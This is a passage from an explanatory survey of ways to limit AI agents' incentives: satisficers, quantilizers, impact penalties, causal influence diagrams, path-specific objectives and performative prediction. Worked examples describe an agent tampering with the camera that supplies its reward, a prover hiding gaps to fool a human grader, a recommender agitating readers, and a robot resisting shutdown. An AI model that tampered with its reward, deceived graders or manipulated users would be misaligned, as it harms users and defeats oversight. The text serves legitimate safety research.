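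In Turner's discussion of the case, the AI may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but it is looking for the plan most likely to prove the conjecture, and leaving resources to people makes a proof less likely. This assumes that the AI ranks futures, not just candidate proofs.

### Settling for enough

One response is to limit the certainty an objective requires. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice" by carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. If the threshold for filling the cauldron is 0.95 and carrying buckets has an expected utility of 0.999, the broom has no reason to look for a better plan.

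However, seizing the waterworks also passes the threshold. Satisficing permits this extreme plan without requiring it, so whether the agent chooses it depends on how it picks from the plans that are good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that one surefire way to satisfice is to build a powerful agent that pursues the goal, and the rule doesn't forbid this.

Turner defined a satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes that are good enough. It is retargetable, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers it. In the off/on machine, for example, one observation history follows "off" and four follow "on". If the utilities 1 to 5 are assigned to these histories in every possible way, and 4 or more is good enough, two histories pass each time. In three-fifths of the assignments, both follow "on", so the satisficer always chooses "on". In the rest, one of them is the blank history after "off",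 and the satisficer is equally likely to choose "on" or "off". Overall it chooses "on" four-fifths of the time, as often as a maximiser does.

As with the earlier counts, we can infer little about any particular objective from this one. It also depends on the satisficer choosing at random. A satisficer that considers the most ordinary plans first, and stops at the first one that passes, will fill the cauldron with a bucket. For the Riemann hypothesis, a threshold of 0.5 would rule out the ordinary plans, and the same satisficer would keep searching until it reached the extreme one. So to avoid extreme plans, a satisficer needs a threshold that ordinary plans can pass and something that makes it consider those plans first.

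### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a rule that builds ordinary behaviour into the choice of action, as an alternative to the maximiser. She published it in 2016. Her example of the problem, from the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

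A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability. D might describe what people do when they face the same task. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from these actions in proportion to D. With this D and q = 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of what people do. With q = 1 it imitates everything they do, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that people might take.

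The probability that the quantilizer picks action a is therefore D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and 0 if it is not, with an adjustment for an action on the boundary. It is never more than D(a)/q. If every action a has some hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

Suppose one in a million of the plans people would come up with for filling a cauldron is catastrophic. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks a catastrophic plan with probability at most one in 10,000, even if all the catastrophic plans have the highest utility, in which case a maximiser would certainly pick one. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are catastrophic or why.

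No other rule with the same guarantee gets more utility than a quantilizer. If a rule chose some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, a hidden harm from that action alone would break the bound. A quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions this maximum probability, which is the best a rule can do within the bound.

The bound also applies to good results, which seriously limits a quantilizer's usefulness. A quantilizer can reliably do things that people do occasionally, but not things they almost never do. For example, if people's attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis succeed once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 succeeds at most once in a million.

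A designer could lower q to improve performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, warns that this seems to work while it increases the risk, until a possibly sudden failure. In the cauldron example, the guarantee is gone by q = 0.000001. Choosing q well requires an estimate of how harmful the base distribution already is, which is hard to make when the harms are hidden.

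The base distribution, D, also has to be safe, because a quantilizer's protection comes from it. Turner's results on power-seeking extend to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, which makes every possible plan equally likely and so doesn't favour ordinary human behaviour. A designer who lacks good data on how people do a task has little basis for constructing a safe D.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He split an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which is everything the designer left out. Taylor's guarantee applies when the implicit reward is never positive. Carey extended it to cases where the implicit reward can be positive but has a known upper limit, though the guarantee weakens as that limit rises.

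To see why, suppose half of the actions people take do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. The good and harm cancel out, so people's behaviour is harmless on average. If the harmful half has the higher explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does 100 points of harm every time. Carey proved that if implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

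He then tested quantilizers in three simple environments where the explicit reward was misleading.

- In a driving task, the true aim was to reach a finish line quickly, but the explicit reward was for being far to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In a hopping task, the explicit reward was for leaning forward. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In a pinball game, the explicit reward was the score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped it there.

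The quantilizers learned from recorded human play, and they did better than the optimiser in all three tasks. Only one of them, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only in the hopping task. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is generous. The theory also predicted the pattern poorly, since its guarantee applied only in pinball. This may be partly because the quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the rule.

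Repeated decisions loosen the bound further. With q = 1/8, each decision can multiply the expected cost by up to 8. If the costs of two decisions add up, the total also grows by at most a factor of 8. But some harms come from combinations, as when someone buys two cleaning products that are toxic only when mixed. The expected cost of these harms can grow by a factor of up to 8 × 8 = 64, and each further decision can multiply it by up to 8 again. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm for computing what to do, but it assumes that costs are independent in a way that excludes such combinations.

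### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty leaves the agent free to maximise but charges it for changing the world. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, measures change by what the agent would be able to do afterwards. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after taking the action, and how well it could have achieved them after doing nothing. In simplified form, the agent maximises

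R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. A factory robot that spills paint loses the ability to achieve goals that need a clean floor, and one that takes control of the factory gains the ability to achieve a great many goals. Both pay.

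Suppose carrying buckets changes the broom's abilities by 0.01 on average, and seizing the waterworks changes them by 0.5. With λ = 0.1, carrying buckets scores 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, and seizing the waterworks scores 0.9999 − 0.05 = 0.9499, so the penalty easily reverses the choice. The same λ is too low for the Riemann hypothesis. If the changes in ability are the same, ordinary work scores 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199 and the extreme plan scores 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The designers would need a λ slightly above 1 to make the agent choose ordinary work, so they have to know roughly how much more the extreme plan scores before the penalty. If they set λ too high, the agent does nothing.

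Turner found that the method made agents cautious in small grid worlds even when he generated the auxiliary goals at random. In more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, agents also avoided side effects without doing worse at their task. These results suggest that designers may not need to list everything they want to protect. But these worlds are tiny compared with a town, and Turner says he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

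The method needs a safe form of inaction as a baseline and accurate estimates of what the agent could do next. It may also miss harm to people that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. Some useful work necessarily has large effects, so a penalty strict enough to stop a takeover might also stop that work.

### Limits on every part of a task

Yudkowsky proposed combining these limits. In articles on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, he described a task-directed AI, which carries out a series of limited orders from people and has no open-ended goal of its own. He defined a task as a goal that the AI can achieve as fully as it needs to by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits. "Fill the cauldron" is limited in space but not in effort, because the broom can always do more to make sure the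 cauldron is full. An order to fill this cauldron within the hour, with a 95% chance of success and as little disturbance as possible, comes much closer to being a task.

An AI given such an order still has to identify what its users mean by a full cauldron. It also needs a workable measure of disturbance and a search method that stops when it has done enough. Satisficers, quantilizers and impact penalties are attempts at the last two. Yudkowsky treated these as open research problems, and thought a task-directed AI would be easier to build safely than one that pursues human values on its own authority.

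The limits also have to hold for whatever the AI builds or sets in motion. A satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. An agent with an impact penalty might build a second agent without one, if it could do so without changing its own abilities. Yudkowsky answered that every sub-goal should also be a task. A broom that follows this rule may hire a helper to carry water, but it has to give the helper a limited order too.

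## Tracing causal paths from an output to its score

A limit on amount or effort can give a program less reason to interfere with the rival shop, but it doesn't show which parts of the world the program could gain from changing. One way to find them is to draw a causal diagram of everything between an output and its score, then follow the arrows. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford have developed this into a formal method that separates output-directed objectives from world-directed ones more exactly.

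### Decisions, world variables and utilities

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is something the system chooses, such as which plan to print. A utility node is part of its score. Every other node is a world variable, such as the weather or the number of customers. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means the system knows that variable when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. The method assumes that the system makes the decision with the highest expected total utility.

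*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs from her decision to illness. She would gain if she could cure her students, but she can't use her decision to control their illness.

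This corrected an earlier version of the method. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had counted an incentive wherever an agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Carey and colleagues pointed out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so.

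### The instrumental control incentive

The standard version of the corrected idea comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Let U be the utility the system gets from an optimal decision, and let X be a world variable. X_d is the value X would have had if the system had decided d instead. U_{X_d} is the utility if the system sticks to its optimal decision but X takes the value X_d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

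E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the system knows when it decides. In other words, imagine that the system could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. If that choice would make a difference to its utility, it has the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the arrows alone determine where these incentives can arise. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the diagram's numbers produces the incentive.

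Suppose first that no causal path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Then either the decision can't influence X, so X has the same value whatever the system decides, or X can't influence the utility. Either way U_{X_d} equals U, and there is no incentive.

Now suppose there is a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, which is 0, every later variable on the path would copy it, and the utility would fall from 1 to 0. The system therefore has an incentive on X with these numbers.

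A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but an existing path means only that some numbers would produce the incentive. This makes the criterion more useful for clearing a design than for proving it dangerous.

### A recommender that changes its reader

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to an algorithm that chooses posts for a reader. The designers want her to click, but they don't want the algorithm to manipulate her into clicking more predictably. The choice of post affects her clicks directly, because she likes some posts more than others, and indirectly, because posts can change her opinions.

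Suppose she clicks a calm post with probability 0.5. She would click an inflammatory post with probability 0.4 if her opinions stayed as they were, but the post agitates her, and once agitated she clicks it with probability 0.7. If the score is real clicks, the inflammatory post has the higher expected score, 0.7 to 0.5.

We can check for the incentive by supposing that the reader sees the inflammatory post but has the opinions she would have had after the calm one. The expected score drops from 0.7 to 0.4, so the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. The causal path runs from the post to her changed opinions, then to her clicks, and then to the score.

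As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the algorithm on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the reader's original preferences. The post still changes her opinions, and her opinions still change what she actually clicks, but no arrow now runs from her opinions or her actual clicks to the score. The calm post now scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. The algorithm still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts she would like.

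The remedy depends on where the predictions come from. If the designers train the model on old records in which half the readers were already agitated, it will predict a click on the inflammatory post with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, and the algorithm will show that post. This agitates the reader as a side effect, though the algorithm has no incentive to agitate her. The criterion doesn't cover side effects, so this design satisfies it. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

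The model also has to stay frozen. If the designers keep updating it with the reader's latest clicks, and the algorithm's score includes later predictions, then today's post can raise tomorrow's score by changing her opinions, which change her recorded clicks, which change the model.

The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the agitated reader clicked the inflammatory post with probability 0.45 instead of 0.7, the diagram would be the same, but the calm post would lead to more real clicks and the algorithm would gain nothing by agitating her.

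### Diagrams for the five scoring rules

The same method works for the five ways of scoring the umbrella shop's program. The table shows only the arrows that lie on a path from the output to the score.

| What the score measures | Paths from the output to the score | Variables that admit an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The rota's own features | rota → score | None |
| Fit of an estimate to last year's sales | estimate → score | None |
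| Fit of a forecast to next month's sales | forecast → score; forecast → owner's order → next month's sales → score | The order and next month's sales |
| A plan's predicted sales | plan → predicted sales → score | Predicted sales |
| A plan's real sales | plan → owner's actions → customers → real sales → score | The owner's actions, the customers and real sales |

Last year's sales affect both the estimate's score and the shop's records, which the program reads, but no arrow runs from the estimate to last year's sales. Everitt and colleagues use a separate term, "response incentive", for a variable that every optimal policy responds to. The program can have a response incentive on last year's sales without any incentive to control them. Designers may want response incentives on other variables too, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button.

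The forecast's longer path belongs in the diagram only if the program's objective takes account of its influence on the owner.

A program that ranks plans by predicted sales passes the criterion more easily than it should. Predicted sales are calculated, so the program has no incentive to influence any real customer. But it may still give its top rank to a plan that involves lying to customers, and if the owner carries out that plan, the harm to customers is a side effect under the criterion.

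All of this assumes the diagram is correct, and data about the system's behaviour may not be enough to show whether it is. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that fit the same data under every policy. Only one has an arrow from a variable X to the utility, and only that diagram shows the incentive.

The off/on machine has the same problem, because until someone rewires the screen, the machine's behaviour doesn't show whether its objective has a path through the screen. If the objective is written in code, one can check the code. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that the arrows often follow from design choices.

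### The grader as part of the world

The rota's diagram has only one arrow, from the rota to its score, which leaves out the person or machine that has to work out the score and record it. If the program's objective is the recorded score, the diagram needs more nodes, because the rota affects what the manager thinks of it, and what she thinks affects the number she types in. The program may then have an incentive to influence the manager's beliefs and, if it can reach the computer that stores the number, to interfere with that computer.

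Suppose a theorem prover has a 10% chance of finding a valid proof for a hard problem, but could instead write an argument with a well-hidden gap. A human grader accepts 98% of valid proofs and 30% of such arguments. If the prover's objective is validity, searching honestly is worth 0.1 and hiding a gap is worth nothing. If its objective is the grader's verdict, searching honestly is worth 0.098 and hiding a gap is worth 0.3, so it hides a gap. On an easy problem, where the prover is sure to find a proof, honest work is worth 0.98 under the second objective, so the path through the grader's beliefs doesn't change what the prover does.

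In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used this path to argue that advanced agents trained by reinforcement learning would interfere with the supply of their own reward. Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, which is always the correct value of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Someone points a camera at the box, and software reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. The agent learns how its actions change the number and picks actions that raise it.

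The magic box removes the problem of judging how good the world is, but it leaves the ambiguity that the agent in the sealed room faced. The agent's training is consistent with its reward being either the number the box displays or the number the camera records. These would differ if the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

Suppose the box shows 0.4, and honest work would raise it to 0.5. The agent assigns probability p to the camera explanation. Holding up the card earns 1 if that explanation is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so it earns 0.4 + 0.6p on average. This is more than 0.5 whenever p is above 1/6. The agent can therefore have reason to try the card even if it thinks the camera explanation is unlikely, and trying it will show which explanation is right.

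People would presumably take the card away. An agent that cares about its reward far into the future would then benefit from anything that helps keep the card in place, much like the AI that keeps checking its paperclip. In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that humanity would probably not survive the use of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The argument applies only to an agent that has to learn where its reward comes from. Cohen says that programmers can give a chess system the exact effect of every move, but that nobody has an equivalent program for the real world. The agent must also plan for future reward and have some way to affect the camera, the software or the people in charge of them.

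The interview lists several designs that might avoid the problem, and each removes a condition the argument depends on. A myopic agent gains nothing from interference that would raise its reward only later, though it could still use a card within reach. A risk-averse agent could judge each action by the less favourable explanation. The card would then be worth 0.4 and honest work 0.5, so the agent would do the work. A system that imitates people doesn't choose its actions by expected reward at all.

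Another objection in the interview is that a trained system may not aim for reward. Turner made the same point about his own theorems. If a trained network chooses its outputs by some other standard, the diagram has to show the paths to that standard, which may not pass through the camera. This is a serious gap in the argument as applied to trained networks, but their actual standards may be no safer.

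A prover that checks candidate proofs in its own code is in a better position than the agent with the camera because it needs no score from the outside world. It scores each candidate during the search, before anything it prints can reach a person. If the checker has a bug, the prover may well find an invalid proof that passes. Its users would get a wrong answer, but acquiring money or computers would still not raise any candidate's score.

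### Scoring only some of the paths

Designers can't always cut every path, because some useful work depends on effects in the world. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed leaving some paths out of the score and keeping the rest. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A reader's political opinions are an example, because designers may have no right to decide what they should be. The price of an asset is another, because influencing it on purpose may be illegal.

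A path-specific objective scores each action by its effects, but holds the delicate variables at the values they would have had after some default action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this leaves no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables. In the recommender example, if the default is the calm post and the reader's opinions are the delicate variable, the inflammatory post scores 0.4 and the calm post scores 0.5.

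Designers need a way to estimate those values, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a default policy the designers trust. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or freeze those variables at their current values. Scoring the recommender by a frozen model of its reader uses the last method.

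Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into the river, and an ordinary agent does so to collect the 10 points. With the person's position frozen, the short way earns nothing while the person stands there, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

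A path-specific objective ensures that the agent gains nothing by pushing the person into the river, but unlike an impact penalty, it doesn't penalize the agent for doing so. If the agent had some other reason to walk through the spot where the person stands, this objective would not stop it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that the delicate variable be unlikely to be harmed when nothing is deliberately pushing on it. They compare a stable but delicate system to a puzzle box, which opens at once when pressed in the right places but stays closed through any amount of clumsy handling. They consider stability hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

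Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated recommender for which the condition fails. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Users who got good recommendations also came back more often. They treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, since winning loyal users through good service seems fair. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

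Path-specific scores are also difficult to work out because they refer to something that may never happen, such as a reader seeing an inflammatory post and staying calm. Designers can sometimes get the score from experiments when there is only one step, but generally not when there are several, because an early change can affect the score both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't. For example, the first post may affect which topics the reader looks up next, and those topics may change both her later clicks and her opinions. Designers then need a simulation or further assumptions.

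Designers have to name the delicate variables in advance. A shop program that can't gain from changing its customers' beliefs might still gain from delaying the rival's deliveries. If the designers treated every world variable as delicate, the program couldn't gain from changing any of them. Its objective would then be output-directed, because its score would depend only on the output and on how the world would have been without it. A forecast would be scored against the sales the shop would have made if the owner had never read it.

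### Intention and incentive

An incentive is a property of a situation and an objective, and a particular system may not act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention, which concerns why a system made the choice it did. In its simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

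In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the payment, because he would not start the fire if the insurance company were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy it. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

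Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. However, a system can have this incentive on a variable without intending the value it causes that variable to take.

Whether the recommender scored on real clicks intends to agitate a reader depends on how often she would click a calm post while agitated. Suppose the probability is 0.8. If the calm post were also guaranteed to agitate her, it would beat the inflammatory post by 0.8 to 0.7, so the algorithm intends to agitate her. Now suppose the probability is 0.5, the same as when she is calm. Even with guaranteed agitation, the calm post would stay at 0.5 and the algorithm would still prefer the inflammatory one, so it intends the click but not the agitation. In both cases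 it has an incentive to influence her opinions, because the inflammatory post would earn only 0.4 without the agitation.

This result is awkward for the definition, since in both cases the inflammatory post wins only because it agitates the reader. The incentive is the more useful warning for a designer who wants to protect her.

Intention has a practical advantage, though, because one can test for it without seeing the system's objective. Ward and colleagues check whether a system changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to earlier experiments with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is usually at the far right of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the right, so collecting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language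 model, to get a user to say "banana". It kept hinting at the fruit when the user said "apple", and stopped when the user said "banana".

The test can give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user had that knowledge. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

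### More than one decision

The criterion for control incentives covers diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues cite a result for diagrams with several decisions, but it concerns which observations are useful to an agent, not what the agent has reason to control. Ward and colleagues likewise left diagrams with several decisions to future work.

One can fit a longer task into a single decision by treating the choice of a whole policy as the decision, or by analysing one step and assuming a fixed policy for the steps after it. Farquhar and colleagues analyse one step and assume the agent will then follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

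What the analyst counts as the decision can change the result, as the grid world with two boxes and a camera shows. Blocking the camera lets the agent push a second box into the hole for another point. If the analyst looks only at the first step and assumes that the agent will stop after one box, blocking the camera gains nothing and takes extra steps, so the analyst finds no reason for the agent to do it. If the decision is the whole policy, a path runs from the policy through the camera and the second box to the score, and blocking the camera nearly doubles the total.

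A tool that answers one question at a time, with a separate score for each answer, fits the one-decision criterion well. If the score adds up over many answers, analyzing one answer can miss what that answer makes possible later.

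## Predictions that change what they predict

A tool that answers one question at a time can still gain from changing the world if people act on its answers. The umbrella shop's sales forecast is a mild case, because the owner's orders make a forecast of 40 as accurate as one of 100. In other cases, one forecast would turn out more accurate than another, and sometimes the more accurate one does harm.

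### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a program publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month, with depositors all rushing to withdraw their money. If it publishes 0.7 or lower, most depositors stay calm and a run is 50% likely. If it publishes anything higher, many panic and a run is 95% likely. The program is scored by the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run), and a lower score is better.

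If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second part is zero when the forecast matches the true probability, which leaves only the first part, the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster can't remove. If depositors are calm, the best forecast is 0.5, with an expected error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they panic, the best forecast is 0.95, with an expected error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both forecasts match the true probability once published, but the one that causes the run has less than a fifth of the expected error.

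This can happen even if the program has no goals about banks, because its score improves when its forecast makes the event easier to predict. Suppose forecasts below 0.3 reassured depositors enough to make a run only 5% likely. A forecast of 0.05 would then also have an expected error of 0.0475, so the program would be indifferent between preventing the run and causing it.

The effect appears only if the program chooses its forecast by the score it would get after publication, which requires it to predict how readers will react to each possible forecast. As with the shop's forecast, a program that only estimates the chance of a run does not use its influence, even if its developers score it by the same squared error.

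The program's track record would not reveal the problem, because across many such banks, runs would follow about 95% of its 0.95 forecasts, and it would look well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape events while making forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Forecasters trained on past data

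*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory and defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, ℓ, on that data:

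PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data the predictions have to match. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces.

A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing a forecast p changes the chance of heads to 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

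| How the forecaster gets its number | Forecast | True chance once published | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits data from before any forecast | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Retrains until its forecast stops changing | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Picks the forecast that will score best | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The forecaster in the last row exaggerates the probability of heads. This makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable, which raises the forecaster's score by more than the exaggeration lowers it.

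Retraining works differently because each round fits the model to data that it can no longer change. When a model forecasts 0.70, the coin lands heads 74% of the time, so its developers retrain it to forecast 0.74, then 0.748, and so on towards 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and changes in the model change the data little enough, but without those conditions it may never reach one.

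In the bank example, the result depends on the forecaster's initial prediction. A forecaster that starts at 0.5 stays there, while one that starts at 0.8 leads to runs at 95% of banks and settles at 0.95. So a forecaster trained only on past data can cause as many runs as one that uses its influence. But its training did not favour 0.95 for its lower error, and making it more capable would not make it search for other ways to cause a panic.

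### Selection that brings the influence back

Developers can bring this influence back without meaning to. Suppose a company trains two forecasters on old records, tries them out in public on different banks for a year, and keeps the one with the smaller error. If one happens to forecast a 0.5 chance of a run and the other 0.95, the higher forecasts cause runs and so prove more accurate, and the company keeps the forecaster that made them. The company has then selected a forecaster for the effects of its forecasts, even though neither program compared forecasts by their effects.

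In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether automatic selection has the same effect. They call an incentive hidden if a system learns as though it were not there, and say that a change in the training method can reveal it.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other was exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting too high therefore increased the error in that round and reduced it in the next. Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a program slightly after each error, almost never exploited this.

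The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted above 0.5, although the measure of error was the same as before.

In the other test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to 0, so the agent should have ignored the next round and defected every time. It did so with ordinary training, but with population-based training it often cooperated, even when selection took place after every round. They suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the extra point when the selection step compares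 it with the others.

The same failure can also occur without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test with a discount rate of 0 and no population to select from. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, because its estimates reflected the same correlation between successive moves. Limiting an objective to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained system will act as if only that step mattered.

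Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change its users' interests and loyalty, similar to the one in the path-specific objectives experiment. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders trained the two ways were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence. The researchers built this influence into small, artificial worlds, so the results don't show how often it matters in real products.

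Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any advantage it sets up goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in both simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work well in the recommender.

### Scoring rules that allow for influence

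Another approach is to change the scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper rules can reward manipulation and found a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

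Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made. In their own bank-run example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1, which is not a fixed point because it makes the actual chance of a run 0.946. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

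They proved that if the event's probability responds smoothly to the forecast in a randomly chosen way, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 will almost never match the true probability. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, where 0 would be a perfect match.

When an event has only two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make this error as small as the designers like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the rule penalizes inaccuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the true chance by at most 0.05, and the designers want to keep the measured error below 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues' rule would then penalize a small misreport about 360 times as much when the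 true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A system trained this way might become much worse at predicting events with a probability near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this kind of unevenness, and that no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

Even where the special rule works, it makes the forecaster only approximately honest. It also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on the version used. Designers could choose a version that favours low forecasts of bank runs, but they would have to know in advance which forecast was safe.

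Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also considered changing how the forecaster chooses. It could treat the chance of the event as fixed while choosing its forecast, then update that chance and choose again. This procedure is much like retraining. It leads to honest forecasts without any preference among the fixed points, but the result depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast.

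### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

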